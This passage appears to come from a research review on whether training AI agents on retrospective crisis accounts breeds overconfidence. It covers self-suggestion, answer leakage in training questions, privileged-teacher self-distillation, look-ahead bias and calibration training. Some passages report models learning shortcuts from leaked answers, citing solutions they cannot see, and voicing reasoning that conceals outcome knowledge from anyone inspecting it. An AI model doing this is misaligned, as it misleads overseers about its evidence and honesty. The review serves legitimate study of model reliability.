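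Post-training could repair the damage, since an agent that practices on simulated outages will find that checking helps. Weihs and colleagues observe that students often improve a great deal when practice follows imitation. Practice fails in their game with the doors, however, because a student that has learned to open the unlocked doors would have to find a long combination by luck. In their own method, the student imitates the teacher only where the student could have made the same choice from what it sees, and learns from rewards elsewhere. Language models are in a better position than the student in that game because plenty of their training text describes people checking things, so they will sometimes try a check in practice and discover that it works.

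### Mistaking a guess for testimony

As an agent works, its own writing becomes part of the text from which it predicts what comes next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can make a model certain without evidence. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that show the expert's choices but not the expert's knowledge. When the model watches the expert open box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there. But when the model has to choose for itself and picks box 1 at random, it treats that choice as if the expert had made it. Its estimate that box 1 holds the prize jumps from 50% to 100%, when it should have stayed at 50%.

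In the outage, the agent might write "the cause is A" as a working guess. Suppose that postmortem authors name the right cause 95% of the time and the wrong one 5% of the time. If the agent reads its own sentence as such an author's, its belief in A becomes

0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05) = 0.98.

Engineers who write during the outage are much less reliable. Suppose they write "the cause is A" in 75% of outages caused by A and 65% of those caused by B, and write "the cause is B" in the rest.

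| What the agent has written | Belief in that cause beforehand | If it reads the sentence as a postmortem author's | If it reads the sentence as an on-call engineer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cause is A" | 70% | 98% | 73% |
| "The cause is B" | 30% | 89% | 38% |

The right answer in every case is the number in the second column, because writing the sentence gives the agent no new information. The error is small if the agent has learned to treat such statements as guesses, and large if it has learned to treat them as findings. Of the mechanisms considered here, this one gives the clearest reason to expect retrospective accounts to do more harm than contemporaneous records, by making the agent overconfident.

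The error also makes the agent respond too little to later evidence. Suppose a tool returns a reading that is five times as likely under cause B as under cause A. An agent that was 70% confident in A should drop to 32% and change its plan, but one whose confidence had been inflated to 98% would drop only to 91%.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar problem with five slot machines, one of which pays out more often than the rest. A program imitated an expert who usually chose the best machine. When the program counted its own past choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs they print. When it learned only from the payouts, it ended up on the best machine in all three. They expect the effect to be negligible when observations are informative, but serious when observations are ambiguous and the agent can't collect more. An agent that has also learned not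 to check would have the same problem even when more observations were available, because it wouldn't collect them.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of this in a language model. The model is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell", then treats its own answer as evidence and elaborates on it. The paper also reports an experiment with a small model and a virtual padlock of 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five changed each time. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code and always got it right, so it came to expect success after its own moves too, although it could only guess the five settings that changed.

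Douglas and colleagues then trained the model further on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. Its expectations of success became more accurate, with a measure of their error falling from 1.39 to 0.18. Because the code is random, training could not improve its guesses, and it opened the padlock about as often as before, in 17.1% of games compared with 16.3%.

This is encouraging, because post-training often uses a model's own attempts this way. But if a simulated outage ends when the agent names a cause, without feedback on whether it was right, the training can't correct the habit. Source labels in the scaffolding, like Diviner's, should also make it easier to tell a tool's reading from the model's own hunch. Still, none of these experiments measured self-suggestion in a full-scale language model during an emergency, and the percentages in the table depend entirely on the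 authors' assumed reliability.

### Which warnings get written up

Even if every account were free of hindsight, the collection could still mislead a model. Suppose that 1,000 warnings of a certain kind occur and 10 of them precede a disaster. People write up all 10 of those cases but only 5 of the 990 harmless ones. In the written record, 10 of 15 such warnings (67%) precede a disaster, although the true rate is 1%.

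The example is only arithmetic, and there seem to be no good figures for how often harmless warnings get written up. But it shows how sensitive the result is to the ratio between the two rates of writing up, here 100% against about 0.5%. That ratio distorts the record even if everything written is true.

An agent that believed the 67% figure would overreact. Suppose calling in the whole team takes 10 hours of work and prevents a disaster that would take 300 hours to fix. At a 67% risk, the call is worth making. At the true risk of 1%, responding to all 1,000 warnings takes 10,000 hours and saves 3,000. After enough false alarms, people would probably stop answering the agent's calls, even for the ten real disasters.

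Replacing postmortems with logs would not solve this if companies keep and publish logs only from serious incidents. Even if each log records real doubt, the collection will still make it look as if warnings usually end badly. A test that compared a model trained on logs with one trained on postmortems of the same events would miss this effect altogether, because both models would learn from the same skewed selection. Complete alarm records would help, and so would plain statements of how often alarms lead to nothing serious, which many manuals and incident statistics contain. A model that has learned these rates could correct for the selection, as a reader could if told that the 15 cases came from 1,000.

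### Questions that give away the answer

No experiment has yet isolated any of these mechanisms in accounts of crises. One of the closest experiments tested what happens when hindsight leaks into training questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn news articles into forecasting questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. The model had access to the article when it wrote each question, and although it was instructed not to reveal the answer, more than 40% of the selected questions contained it.

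They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on different versions of the material. Training on 30,000 questions exactly as the first model had written them made Qwen3-8B worse at forecasting. Training on 30,000 questions from which a second model had removed the giveaways made it better. It improved even more with only 10,000 questions that had been through all their quality checks. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the leaks "perhaps" taught the model shortcuts. When a question contains its own answer, training rewards the model for finding that answer rather than weighing evidence, which doesn't help it with questions that don't contain the answer.

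The model earned rewards for its answers, and the questions themselves contained the giveaways. This is quite different from reading histories in pretraining, so the result is more relevant to post-training, where an agent could learn the same shortcut from exercises based on finished postmortems.

The experiment is also evidence against distrusting all retrospective text. Even the successful versions used questions from news reports of the outcome, and those reports were good material for teaching foresight once someone had hidden the ending.

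### Teachers who have seen the solution

In 2026 many researchers worked on a training method that comes even closer to learning from an author who knows the ending. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews this method, called on-policy self-distillation, as it applies to mathematics. A model first attempts a problem. A second copy of the model, whose only advantage is having the solution in its prompt, then gives its own probabilities for each next token in the attempt, and training moves the first copy's probabilities towards these. In early studies the method matched reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers, while generating far less text. Its main failure is what Robert and Qader call collapse, in which the model becomes able to produce fewer and fewer lines of reasoning.

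A student model trained by a teacher that sees the solution sometimes behaves as if it could see the solution too. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) show an answer in which a trained model with no access to a solution wrote that "the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation". Such references became steadily more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* warns that good overall scores can hide this kind of leak. In an outage, the equivalent would be an agent citing a database reading that no tool has returned.

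Yang and colleagues also prove that the best such a student can do is average the teacher's behavior over the information the student cannot see, as Weihs and colleagues had found for imitation in general. For comparison, Yang and colleagues used a larger teacher that saw only what the student saw. The student grew steadily more like this teacher, whereas with the informed teacher the difference soon stopped shrinking. The problem therefore seems to come from the hidden information rather than from imitation itself.

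A solution in the prompt can also make a model express less doubt, especially if it includes the full reasoning. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" in a model's work on 100 mathematics problems. The model used 182.5 of these words per problem without a solution, 159.8 when given only the final write-up of one, and 8.8 when given a full solution with all the reasoning that led to it.

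Kim and colleagues then trained the model separately on two sets of 800 correct solutions that it had written itself. After training on solutions it had written unaided, its score on AIME 2024, a competition exam, fell slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. After training on solutions it had written while looking at the answer, its score fell to 20.2%. The solutions in the second set were also much shorter, so the model may have learned to skip steps as well as to drop its doubts. To separate these effects, the researchers penalized the doubting words directly, without an informed teacher. Scores fell again, though by less, and the answers again became shorter.

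*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, tested models without giving them the solution. Five models were told to solve problems without expressing doubt, then trained on their own correct answers. All five did worse on the exam afterwards, and the strongest fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. The exam has only 30 questions, and Robert and Qader warn that scores can differ by up to 15 points between runs of the same model. Chance could therefore explain some of the smaller drops, but a 37-point drop is hard to explain by chance.

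Expressing doubt did not always help. In chemistry exercises with only six types of problem, self-distillation made answers both shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues conclude that expressed doubt matters most when a model meets unfamiliar problems. If that holds for emergencies, an agent trained on confident accounts might handle familiar faults such as locked tables well but do badly with a fault that nobody has seen before.

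### Does the teacher's confidence rub off?

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, asked models to state their confidence after each answer. A teacher that has seen the solution can reasonably be almost certain, but a student that copies it learns to sound certain without the teacher's evidence. The paper also proves that confidence based on the teacher's success is too high for the student on average. Developers choose solutions and demonstrations that help, so the teacher succeeds more often than the student will.

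Zhang and colleagues' measurements are less alarming than their paper's title. On science questions, this training raised Qwen3-8B's stated confidence from 90% to 97% and its accuracy from 31% to 49%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in all eight of their comparisons because accuracy rose more than confidence, although they describe such results as worsening overconfidence. The clearest damage was to discrimination, the model's ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. On one set of tasks that required tools, the trained model stated nearly 100% confidence for almost everything, and a right answer received a higher figure than a wrong one in only 8.5% of pairs, down from 39.6%. On other tasks, discrimination sometimes improved.

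The problem has a fairly simple fix. Zhang and colleagues kept the informed teacher's reasoning but replaced its confidence with the student's own success rate. On the tool tasks, this cut the gap from 32 points to less than 1, and accuracy rose slightly. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the method as improving calibration while retaining accuracy. For accounts of crises, the equivalent would be to keep what a postmortem teaches about causes but base the agent's confidence on how often it has succeeded in practice.

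Models can also be underconfident. *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared what models expected of their own actions with what happened. When the two differed in tasks with a single answer, the model had usually expected to succeed but failed. In a task with many turns, it had more often expected to fail but succeeded. Emergencies take many turns, so an agent trained with hindsight will not necessarily err towards confidence.

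### How much the teacher gives away

A teacher with information its student lacks can help the student a lot if it uses that information carefully. Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, trained a small model to do household tasks in a text game, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The teacher had access to the location of every object and corrected the student's mistakes, but it was instructed not to reveal information the student lacked. For example, it could suggest searching the places where mugs usually are instead of sending the student straight to the right shelf. The student succeeded in 91% of unfamiliar games when the teacher made moderate use of its extra information, 73.1% when the teacher used very little of it, and 5.22% when the teacher used it freely.

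That is a very wide range for one kind of privileged information, which suggests that how an author uses hindsight matters more than whether the author has it. A postmortem that explains which check would have separated the likely causes resembles the careful teacher, while one that only calls the cause obvious from the connection count resembles the teacher who sends the student to a shelf the student has no reason to choose.

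Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, found a milder version of the same pattern. He showed the teacher only the first half of the solution, then added limited guidance from the rest. Compared with a teacher that followed the full solution, this reduced leaks and unsupported shortcuts by 21.7% and raised average scores by 2.3 points. But students of the fully informed teacher still scored almost 10 points higher than the model had before training, so full hindsight reduced the benefit of training without eliminating it.

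The setups in all these studies differ in important ways from pretraining on histories. Self-distillation trains a model to match an informed teacher at each token of the model's own attempts. A postmortem in pretraining is one document among billions, and the model does not have to act on it. Most of the tasks were mathematics or science questions with one right answer and nothing to look up, so the results are weak evidence about whether an agent would skip a useful check.

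### Why varied text need not have this effect

The formula for the imitation gap averages over authors the student can't tell apart, but a language model often can tell them apart. Douglas and colleagues cite the view that a language model simulates a weighted mix of all the authors who could have written the text so far. A page that begins with a title, a date and a summary of the root cause probably has an author who knew the outcome, whereas the line "09:23. Cause or symptom?" probably came from someone who didn't.

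Suppose the training text contains nine postmortems for every log. If 90% of logs and 1% of postmortems contain passages in the terse style of a log, then about 91% of the documents with such passages are logs. A model that continues such a passage should mostly write as people do when they don't know what is happening, even though 90% of its training documents are postmortems.

Pretraining on retrospective accounts also rewards calibrated predictions of what the text will say. At the words "the cause was", what follows is uncertain unless the text has already revealed it. If accounts that begin this way name a locked table 70% of the time, a model minimizes its average penalty by giving that answer a probability of 70%. A model that gave it 98% would be penalized heavily in the other cases. This calibration doesn't fully carry over to real incidents, because the selection of what gets written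 up distorts the frequencies, and many postmortems name the cause in the first paragraph, which leaves nothing to predict.

An agent in a live emergency is answering instructions in a format its developers designed, rather than continuing a log or a postmortem, and post-training largely determines which kind of author it resembles. Developers who want it to write like a careful on-call engineer have to show it examples, preferably real logs, because synthetic logs based on postmortems have the right style but can still contain hindsight.

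## Do remembered outcomes steer current models, and does this reach new events?

Look-ahead bias occurs when a forecast for a past date uses information from after that date. It concerns economists who test language models on past data, because the models' training text usually includes what happened next. Experiments from 2026 show that remembered outcomes steer many current models, even when they are instructed to ignore later events. The experiments are much weaker evidence that this harms an agent in a new emergency, where the model has no outcome to remember.

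### The same figures under different dates

In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models from seven companies monthly snapshots of the US economy. The 258 snapshots run from January 2005 to June 2026, and each contains only the figures published by its date. For every snapshot, each model wrote eight short hypotheses about where markets were heading, and Jia counted how many were bearish, meaning they predicted a fall. Each snapshot came in four versions.

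| Version | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Full | Figures, date and other details from the period |
| Date only | Figures and date |
| Date hidden | Figures, without the date or details that would give it away |
| False date | Figures, with a date 66 months away from the true one |

Jia then compared 11 crisis months, drawn from the 2008–09 financial crisis, the 2020 Covid crash and the 2022 inflation, with 36 calm months, covering all of 2013, 2014 and 2017. The crisis-calm gap is the share of bearish hypotheses in crisis months minus the share in calm months. Some gap is reasonable, since the figures for a crisis month may well look worse. But if a model's gap is, for example, 35 percentage points with the date shown and 10 without it, the date alone adds 25 points.

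In the false-date version, figures from a calm month can carry a label such as September 2008. Jia calculated the gap twice from the same answers, sorting them first by false date and then by true date, and subtracted the second gap from the first. A model scores around zero or below if it relies on the figures, and gets a large positive score if it expects a crisis because of the label.

| Training generation | Models measured | Effect of the date alone (points) | False-date effect (points) | Models with a clear effect |
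|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3 | −9.6 to +5.6 | +0.8 to +7.6 (two models) | 0 |
| 2025 | 5 | +6.3 to +41.6 | +1.6 to +49.5 | 4 |
| 2026 | 6 | +14.4 to +33.2 | +16.1 to +45.0 | 6 |

The fifteenth model, Llama 3.2 3B, gave too few usable answers to measure. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest false-date effect, at 49.5 points. The false date led the most affected models to apply a crisis outlook to figures from another period. These models mentioned the false year in 86% to 100% of their answers, and up to 77% of answers referred to recognizable events from that time.

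Remembering outcomes isn't enough to produce this effect. When Jia gave Llama 3.1 70B only a date and asked which way the market had gone, it answered correctly for 68% of months, but showing it the date did not make its hypotheses for crisis months more bearish. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 2025, also remembered outcomes without showing the effect. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model of similar size from the same company, had a date effect of 23.7 points. Jia cannot say why the two differ. The newer models differ in both their training methods and how recent their training text is. Among the models with a measurable cutoff, the effect appeared in all those with cutoffs after April 2024 and in none of the others.

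As a placebo test, Jia also looked at months after each model's cutoff, for which the model has no outcome to recall. In nine of the ten models with a clear date effect (the tenth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was not tested this way), showing the date changed the overall share of bearish hypotheses by between −7.3 and +4.0 points. A date therefore seems to matter mainly when the model associates it with something. However, the test did not examine new crises separately, so it doesn't show how the models would react to one.

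The study has other limits. Its 11 crisis months come from only three episodes, and its main task is one kind of economic forecast. In a smaller check with US government bond yields, all three models tested showed a date effect and two showed a clear false-date effect. Jia recorded only the direction of each forecast, so we don't know whether the models were overconfident. The results can also depend on technical settings. When Qwen3.6-27B ran at higher numerical precision, its date effect fell from 19.3 points to 5.6, but its false-date effect remained. The fall could be due to chance.

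### Telling a model to forget

People who test forecasting on past events often instruct the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and more than 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The instruction was to use nothing from after January 1, 2023. About 200 questions were settled before every model's cutoff, and the rest were settled after every model's cutoff.

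If the instruction worked fully, the models would do equally well on both groups of questions, but it closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions and 33% for questions about politics and geopolitics. Famous crises are among the most widely covered events, and Li and colleagues suggest that widely covered events leave a deeper trace, which is harder to suppress.

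Three of the nine were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Their remaining gap was 0.086, compared with 0.064 for the other six. When the prompt asked every model to reason step by step, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Yet 98.8% of the reasoning models' written reasoning did not refer to later events, a slightly higher share than for the other six. Anyone who looked for look-ahead bias by reading that reasoning would have missed most of the bias.

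Li and colleagues give good evidence that the later questions were not simply harder. Early forecasts by people on Metaculus had similar Brier scores on the older questions (0.232) and the newer ones (0.243). They also compared two models on the same questions, all from the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1, which has a September 2024 cutoff, scored 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which has a cutoff around the end of that year, scored 0.136. On questions later than both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so it isn't just the better forecaster. However, a later cutoff also provides more background on the weeks before each event, and this comparison cannot separate the effect of that background from the effect of having read the outcome.

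Better instructions help models keep to a supposed knowledge cutoff. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first restate the cutoff and then recall a relevant fact from before it. On questions that depended only indirectly on later events, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%, while asking it to think step by step reduced the rate to 25.1%. Even the best prompts failed often enough to make a test unreliable.

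A remembered outcome can be very hard to tell from a reasoned forecast. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) includes an answer from Kimi-K2, an open model. The prompt gave the model US economic figures for May 2005, including an interest rate of 3%, and told it to use no other information from after May 2002. The model forecast that the rate would be 5% a year later, based on how quickly the central bank had raised rates in 1994 and 1999. The rate in May 2006 was 5%. We can't tell from the answer alone whether the model made a sensible forecast from precedent or remembered the number and attached an argument to it.

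### Recalling an outcome is different from carrying over a habit

This is a serious problem for anyone who tests agents on past crises. An agent that does well in a replay of the 2008 financial crisis may only be remembering how it ended. *Hindcast* points out that the problem returns with every new model release, because an event after the training cutoff of this year's models may come before the cutoff of next year's.

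But in such tests, the bias makes a model look better than it is. That advantage disappears on new events, but it doesn't follow that the bias will make the model do worse in a new emergency. Gao and colleagues found this pattern when they had Llama-3.3-70B predict share prices from news headlines. Before the model's training cutoff, its predictions were more strongly linked to outcomes for the companies and dates it seemed to remember. A typical increase in their measure of recall strengthened that link by about 32%. For 2024, after the cutoff, they found no such effect.

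The claim about emergencies therefore depends on what carries over to events the model has never read about. This could be a general habit or a tendency to anchor on the outcome of a famous case.

Cloudflare's outage of November 2025 illustrates the difference between recalling an event's outcome and applying it to a new event. A model trained on the company's postmortem can recall that there was no attack, so it will appear to handle the false leads well when tested on that outage. The postmortem can't establish whether a new outage with similar symptoms is an attack, but the model might dismiss the possibility because there was none last time. It can do this without a stored outcome for the new outage, as long as the two outages are similar enough.

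Models also differ in how they respond when they have nothing to recall. Li and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. They told it to ignore later events, but it answered 100% and cited the parliamentary votes that made this possible. They also asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. The model reasoned that countries had been signing at about one a month and answered 67%. No country signed, but 67% was a sensible forecast. *DatedGPT* reports a less reassuring case, in which a small model trained on text from before 2024 made up an answer about a software product released in 2025.

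Neither example involves an emergency. The 2026 Middle East war began after the models' training cutoffs, so forecasts made during it are better evidence of how models handle an emergency when they have no outcome to recall.

### What the false dates show about resemblance

Jia's false-date test is the best evidence in these studies for outcome anchoring. The models were given figures that did not fit a crisis, but many still based their answers on what they remembered of the period. Something similar could happen in a new emergency if a user described a bank failure as "another Lehman", or if the agent retrieved a report on an old case that only superficially resembled the new one.

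However, the prompt in this test supplied the comparison with 2008 by stating the date as a fact. If the date had been true, anyone who had read about that autumn would have been right to expect markets to fall. A person given a short table of figures and a date might well trust the date more. The models' main mistake was to believe the false date, which is a different problem from confusing a new situation with 2008 because the two are similar. A new emergency has a new date, and new dates had little effect in the placebo test.

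The version with the date hidden is closer to what an agent would face, because it contains real crisis figures without a label. For Qwen3.6-27B, Jia reports a crisis-calm gap in this version of −3.5 points in the standard run, which is indistinguishable from zero, and +6.6 points at higher numerical precision, which is barely distinguishable from zero. So the figures alone did little to make this model predict a crisis.

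When Jia asked GPT-5.5 to date the unlabeled snapshots, it named the right year for 100% of those from before 2025. Yet adding the date to the prompt widened its crisis-calm gap by 21.5 points. A model that can recognize a past case apparently may not make full use of it until the prompt names it.

These results suggest that resemblance alone steers models less than an explicit label does, at least with economic figures. Jia cautions that models still have the knowledge when the date is hidden, even without the date to prompt it, so this version may understate the influence of memory. Tables of growth and inflation are also much harder to link to a particular event than reports of an unexplained pneumonia among workers at a food market, which would recall one particular epidemic.

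Adding other details from the period made no clear difference for 13 of the 15 models once the date was visible. But for GPT-5.4-mini, it widened the gap by another 19.4 points, more than the date had. An agent in a real emergency receives many such details.

Eliseev and Seleznev come closest to testing how models handle a new crisis that looks like an old one. They gave three open models the interest rate, inflation and growth figures for 80 past quarters, once with the true date and once with a date in February 2030, and collected 100 forecasts for each. In the stricter of their two tests, the prompt also told the models to ignore everything from the three years before the true date. The forecasts should have been the same under both dates if the models used only the figures and general economic principles, but none of the three models passed.

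Given the figures from November 2008, the models produced significantly different forecasts depending on the date. They therefore did not treat a quarter in 2030 with those figures simply as a repeat of 2008. This counts against the strongest form of outcome anchoring, in which matching figures would be enough to make a model recall the old outcome. It doesn't rule out a weaker effect. Eliseev and Seleznev point out that a model might find a similar precedent in the figures and use it to fill in what the prompt leaves out.

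None of these studies directly tested whether a new event's resemblance to a remembered one changes a model's forecast when the evidence stays the same. To do so, researchers could write two reports of an invented outbreak with the same number of cases, the same rate of spread and the same gaps in what doctors know. One would include superficial details from the early days of Covid, such as the food market, and the other would replace them with unfamiliar details that are no more or less worrying. If a model gave the first outbreak a much higher chance of becoming a pandemic, that would be outcome anchoring, since the model could not have memorized the outcome of an invented outbreak.

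### Models trained only on old text

Another approach is to keep the outcome out of the model instead of disguising the event. Several groups have done this by training models from scratch on historical text alone. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes such a model as having "no posterior knowledge to suppress". Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can make a modern model fully set aside what it knows about later events. They compare the model to a historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 and cannot forget the war that followed.

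Göttlich and colleagues built Ranke-4B, a family of four-billion-parameter models with training cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. In principle, these models could separate recall of an outcome from anchoring on earlier crises. Suppose researchers gave the 1913 and 1946 models the diplomatic telegrams of July 1914. The 1913 model could not recall the First World War, so it would have to forecast from the telegrams, general knowledge and earlier crises. It might expect the great powers to avoid fighting each other, as they had during the Balkan Wars of 1912–13. The 1946 model would also have the actual outcome in its training text, so recall should explain much of the difference between their forecasts. Researchers could then test how strongly precedent steers the 1913 model by changing details that make the telegrams resemble an earlier crisis but have no bearing on the outcome.

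Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Göttlich and colleagues describe no such test of Ranke-4B in their article, which refers readers to a public repository for detailed results. *A Language Model from 1913*, which presents TypewriterLM, mentions forecasting later events only as future work.

Testing has gone a little further with talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930. As a measure of surprise, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, calculated the probability the model assigned to short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The probabilities were lower for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. These probabilities aren't forecasts, because a description of an event in 1960 may be improbable due to its new words and names, whether or not the event itself was hard to foresee.

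These models are also too weak for a fair test. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that TypewriterLM could give the right year and some correct detail for 6.2% of events before its cutoff, and Talkie for 34.5% of events before its own. A model that can't recall the Franco-Prussian War can't anchor on it, so finding no anchoring in TypewriterLM would mean very little.

Some later information has also leaked in. Talkie has some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM produced an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because its training collection included later volumes of a series that began before 1913. TypewriterLM's answers show leaks for well under 1% of later events, but the outbreak of a world war is the kind of event that would leak.

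Post-training also introduces modern habits. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade Talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. They say this inevitably affects Talkie's behavior. If Talkie responded cautiously to the 1914 telegrams, it might have learned that caution from a 2026 model. TypewriterLM's developers reduced this problem by building its sample answers almost entirely from words in the old texts.

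Talkie has a "modern twin", a model with the same architecture and training compute but trained on recent web pages. The two differ in much more than their cutoffs, because Talkie's text covers different subjects in different language and comes from scans full of transcription errors. In controlled tests, models learned only 30% as efficiently from raw machine transcriptions as from human ones, or about 70% after simple cleaning. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 to see whether this changed their view that morals have declined. They acknowledge that no available model differs from a historical one in its cutoff alone, so they cannot attribute the effect entirely to the cutoff.

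The *DatedGPT* family is a better match in this respect. Its models each have 1.3 billion parameters and about 100 billion tokens of training text, and their cutoffs are a year apart. None of the text comes from old scans. Researchers could give the first reports of a pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan to one model whose text ends before 2020 and another whose text includes the pandemic. However, models this small may be too weak to interpret the reports well.

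Even a perfect set of training cutoffs would leave in the histories written before each cutoff, so it could not replace a matched test of histories against contemporaneous records. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from a collection of library books, with small amounts from parliamentary debates and court proceedings. Its developers did not study the effect of changing this mixture. Talkie's collection includes both newspapers and books, so much of the material for a first attempt at the matched test already exists.

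## Does handling of uncertainty learned in other fields carry over to emergencies?

Besides accounts of past crises, a language model's training text contains weather forecasts, betting odds, medical textbooks that list several possible diagnoses for the same symptoms, and scientific papers that state their margins of error. Defenders of current training methods argue that such material teaches a general skill of weighing evidence. If they are right, a model can apply that skill to the incomplete evidence in an emergency, and learning from any number of tidy postmortems will do little harm.

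Graded practice makes this argument stronger. Developers can have a model answer thousands of questions, compare its stated confidence with how often it is right, and train it until the two match. They don't need to know whether the overconfidence came from histories. But this is practical only where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics, trivia and past news, so the argument works only if what the model learns from those subjects carries over to a live emergency.

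### How a score can reward truthful confidence

Suppose the evidence supports a probability p that a new release caused an outage, and an agent states a probability q. The Brier score charges the agent (1 − q)² if the release was at fault and q² if it wasn't. The average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term, p(1 − p), does not depend on what the agent states. The term before it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the agent does best by stating the probability the evidence supports.

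Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper", and some sensible-looking rules lack it. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference between q and the outcome rather than its square, the agent would do best to answer 0% whenever p was below 50%.

Proper scoring rules differ in how much weight they give to rare disasters. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, but an agent estimates 0.1%. Under the Brier score, this mistake adds about 0.00008 to the average penalty, while overstating a 30% chance as 40% adds 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. Training with the Brier score therefore gives a model very little incentive to tell a one-in-a-hundred danger from a one-in-a-thousand danger. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened, and the two mistakes add 0.014 and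 0.022.

### Practice on past news

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the logarithmic score to train Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events in politics, business and the economy. For each question, the model had only news from before a set date, and the outcome came after the model's knowledge cutoff. A second model looked up the outcomes, which were used only to calculate the score.

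Turtel and colleagues then tested the model on 293 separate questions from Metaculus. Its Brier score improved from 0.247, roughly the score for always answering 50%, to 0.179. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and outcomes, fell from 0.22 to 0.10.

This method uses hindsight only to grade answers. Developers could apply it to outages by cutting each incident log off at minute 12 and using the postmortem only to grade the answer. Retrospective accounts would then help correct overconfidence, including any they had caused.

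The choice of reward matters a lot. Chandak and colleagues, who also ran the test of leaked answers, compared three rewards on open-ended forecasting questions. The model gave a short answer and a probability q that the answer was right. In their version of the Brier score, where higher is better, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q².

Rewarding only right answers pushed this score below zero, so the model would have scored better by stating 0% confidence in everything. When the score was the only reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding the two rewards together gave the best results and reduced "Unknown" to about 4% of answers.

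An answer with a probability p of being right scores at most p² on average, so a guess with a 10% chance scores at most 0.01. Adding one point for a correct answer raises that to 0.11 without changing the best choice of q. This matters in an outage because an engineer at minute 12 can check a short list of unlikely causes, but an answer of "unknown" gives them nothing to check.

The forecasting practice also improved calibration on three tests unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects). We would expect this if handling uncertainty is a general skill.

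But even within forecasting, the benefit did not always carry over from one kind of question to another. Training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised the model's score on such questions from −0.009 to 0.086, but did not help it with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised the open-ended score only to 0.004. People ask both kinds of question in an emergency, such as "What is causing this?" and "Will it spread?", and training on one kind may help little with the other.

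A model's confidence can also become a weaker guide to whether it is right when the news source changes. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested another small model trained on the questions that Chandak and colleagues had collected. When its stated confidence was 93%, it was right 70% of the time. On the usual test questions, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 76% of pairs, where chance is 50%. This fell to 59% on questions from Al Jazeera, a source outside the training set.

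### From mathematics to facts, and from facts to mathematics

Three studies trained models to state their confidence in one field and then tested them in another. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics and tested them on factual questions. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) trained them on factual questions and tested them on school mathematics. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained them on mathematics and tested them on science and factual questions. The table shows the calibration error before and after training.

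| Study | What the training used | Field of training | New field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | One reward for answers and confidence together | 0.51 → 0.11 | 0.64 → 0.35 |
| Ni and colleagues | Separate rewards for answers and confidence | 0.51 → 0.14 | 0.64 → 0.48 |
| Ni and colleagues | A small companion network that estimates confidence | 0.51 → 0.10 | 0.64 → 0.10 |
| Jenane and colleagues | Brier score | 0.42 → 0.16 | 0.32 → 0.33 |
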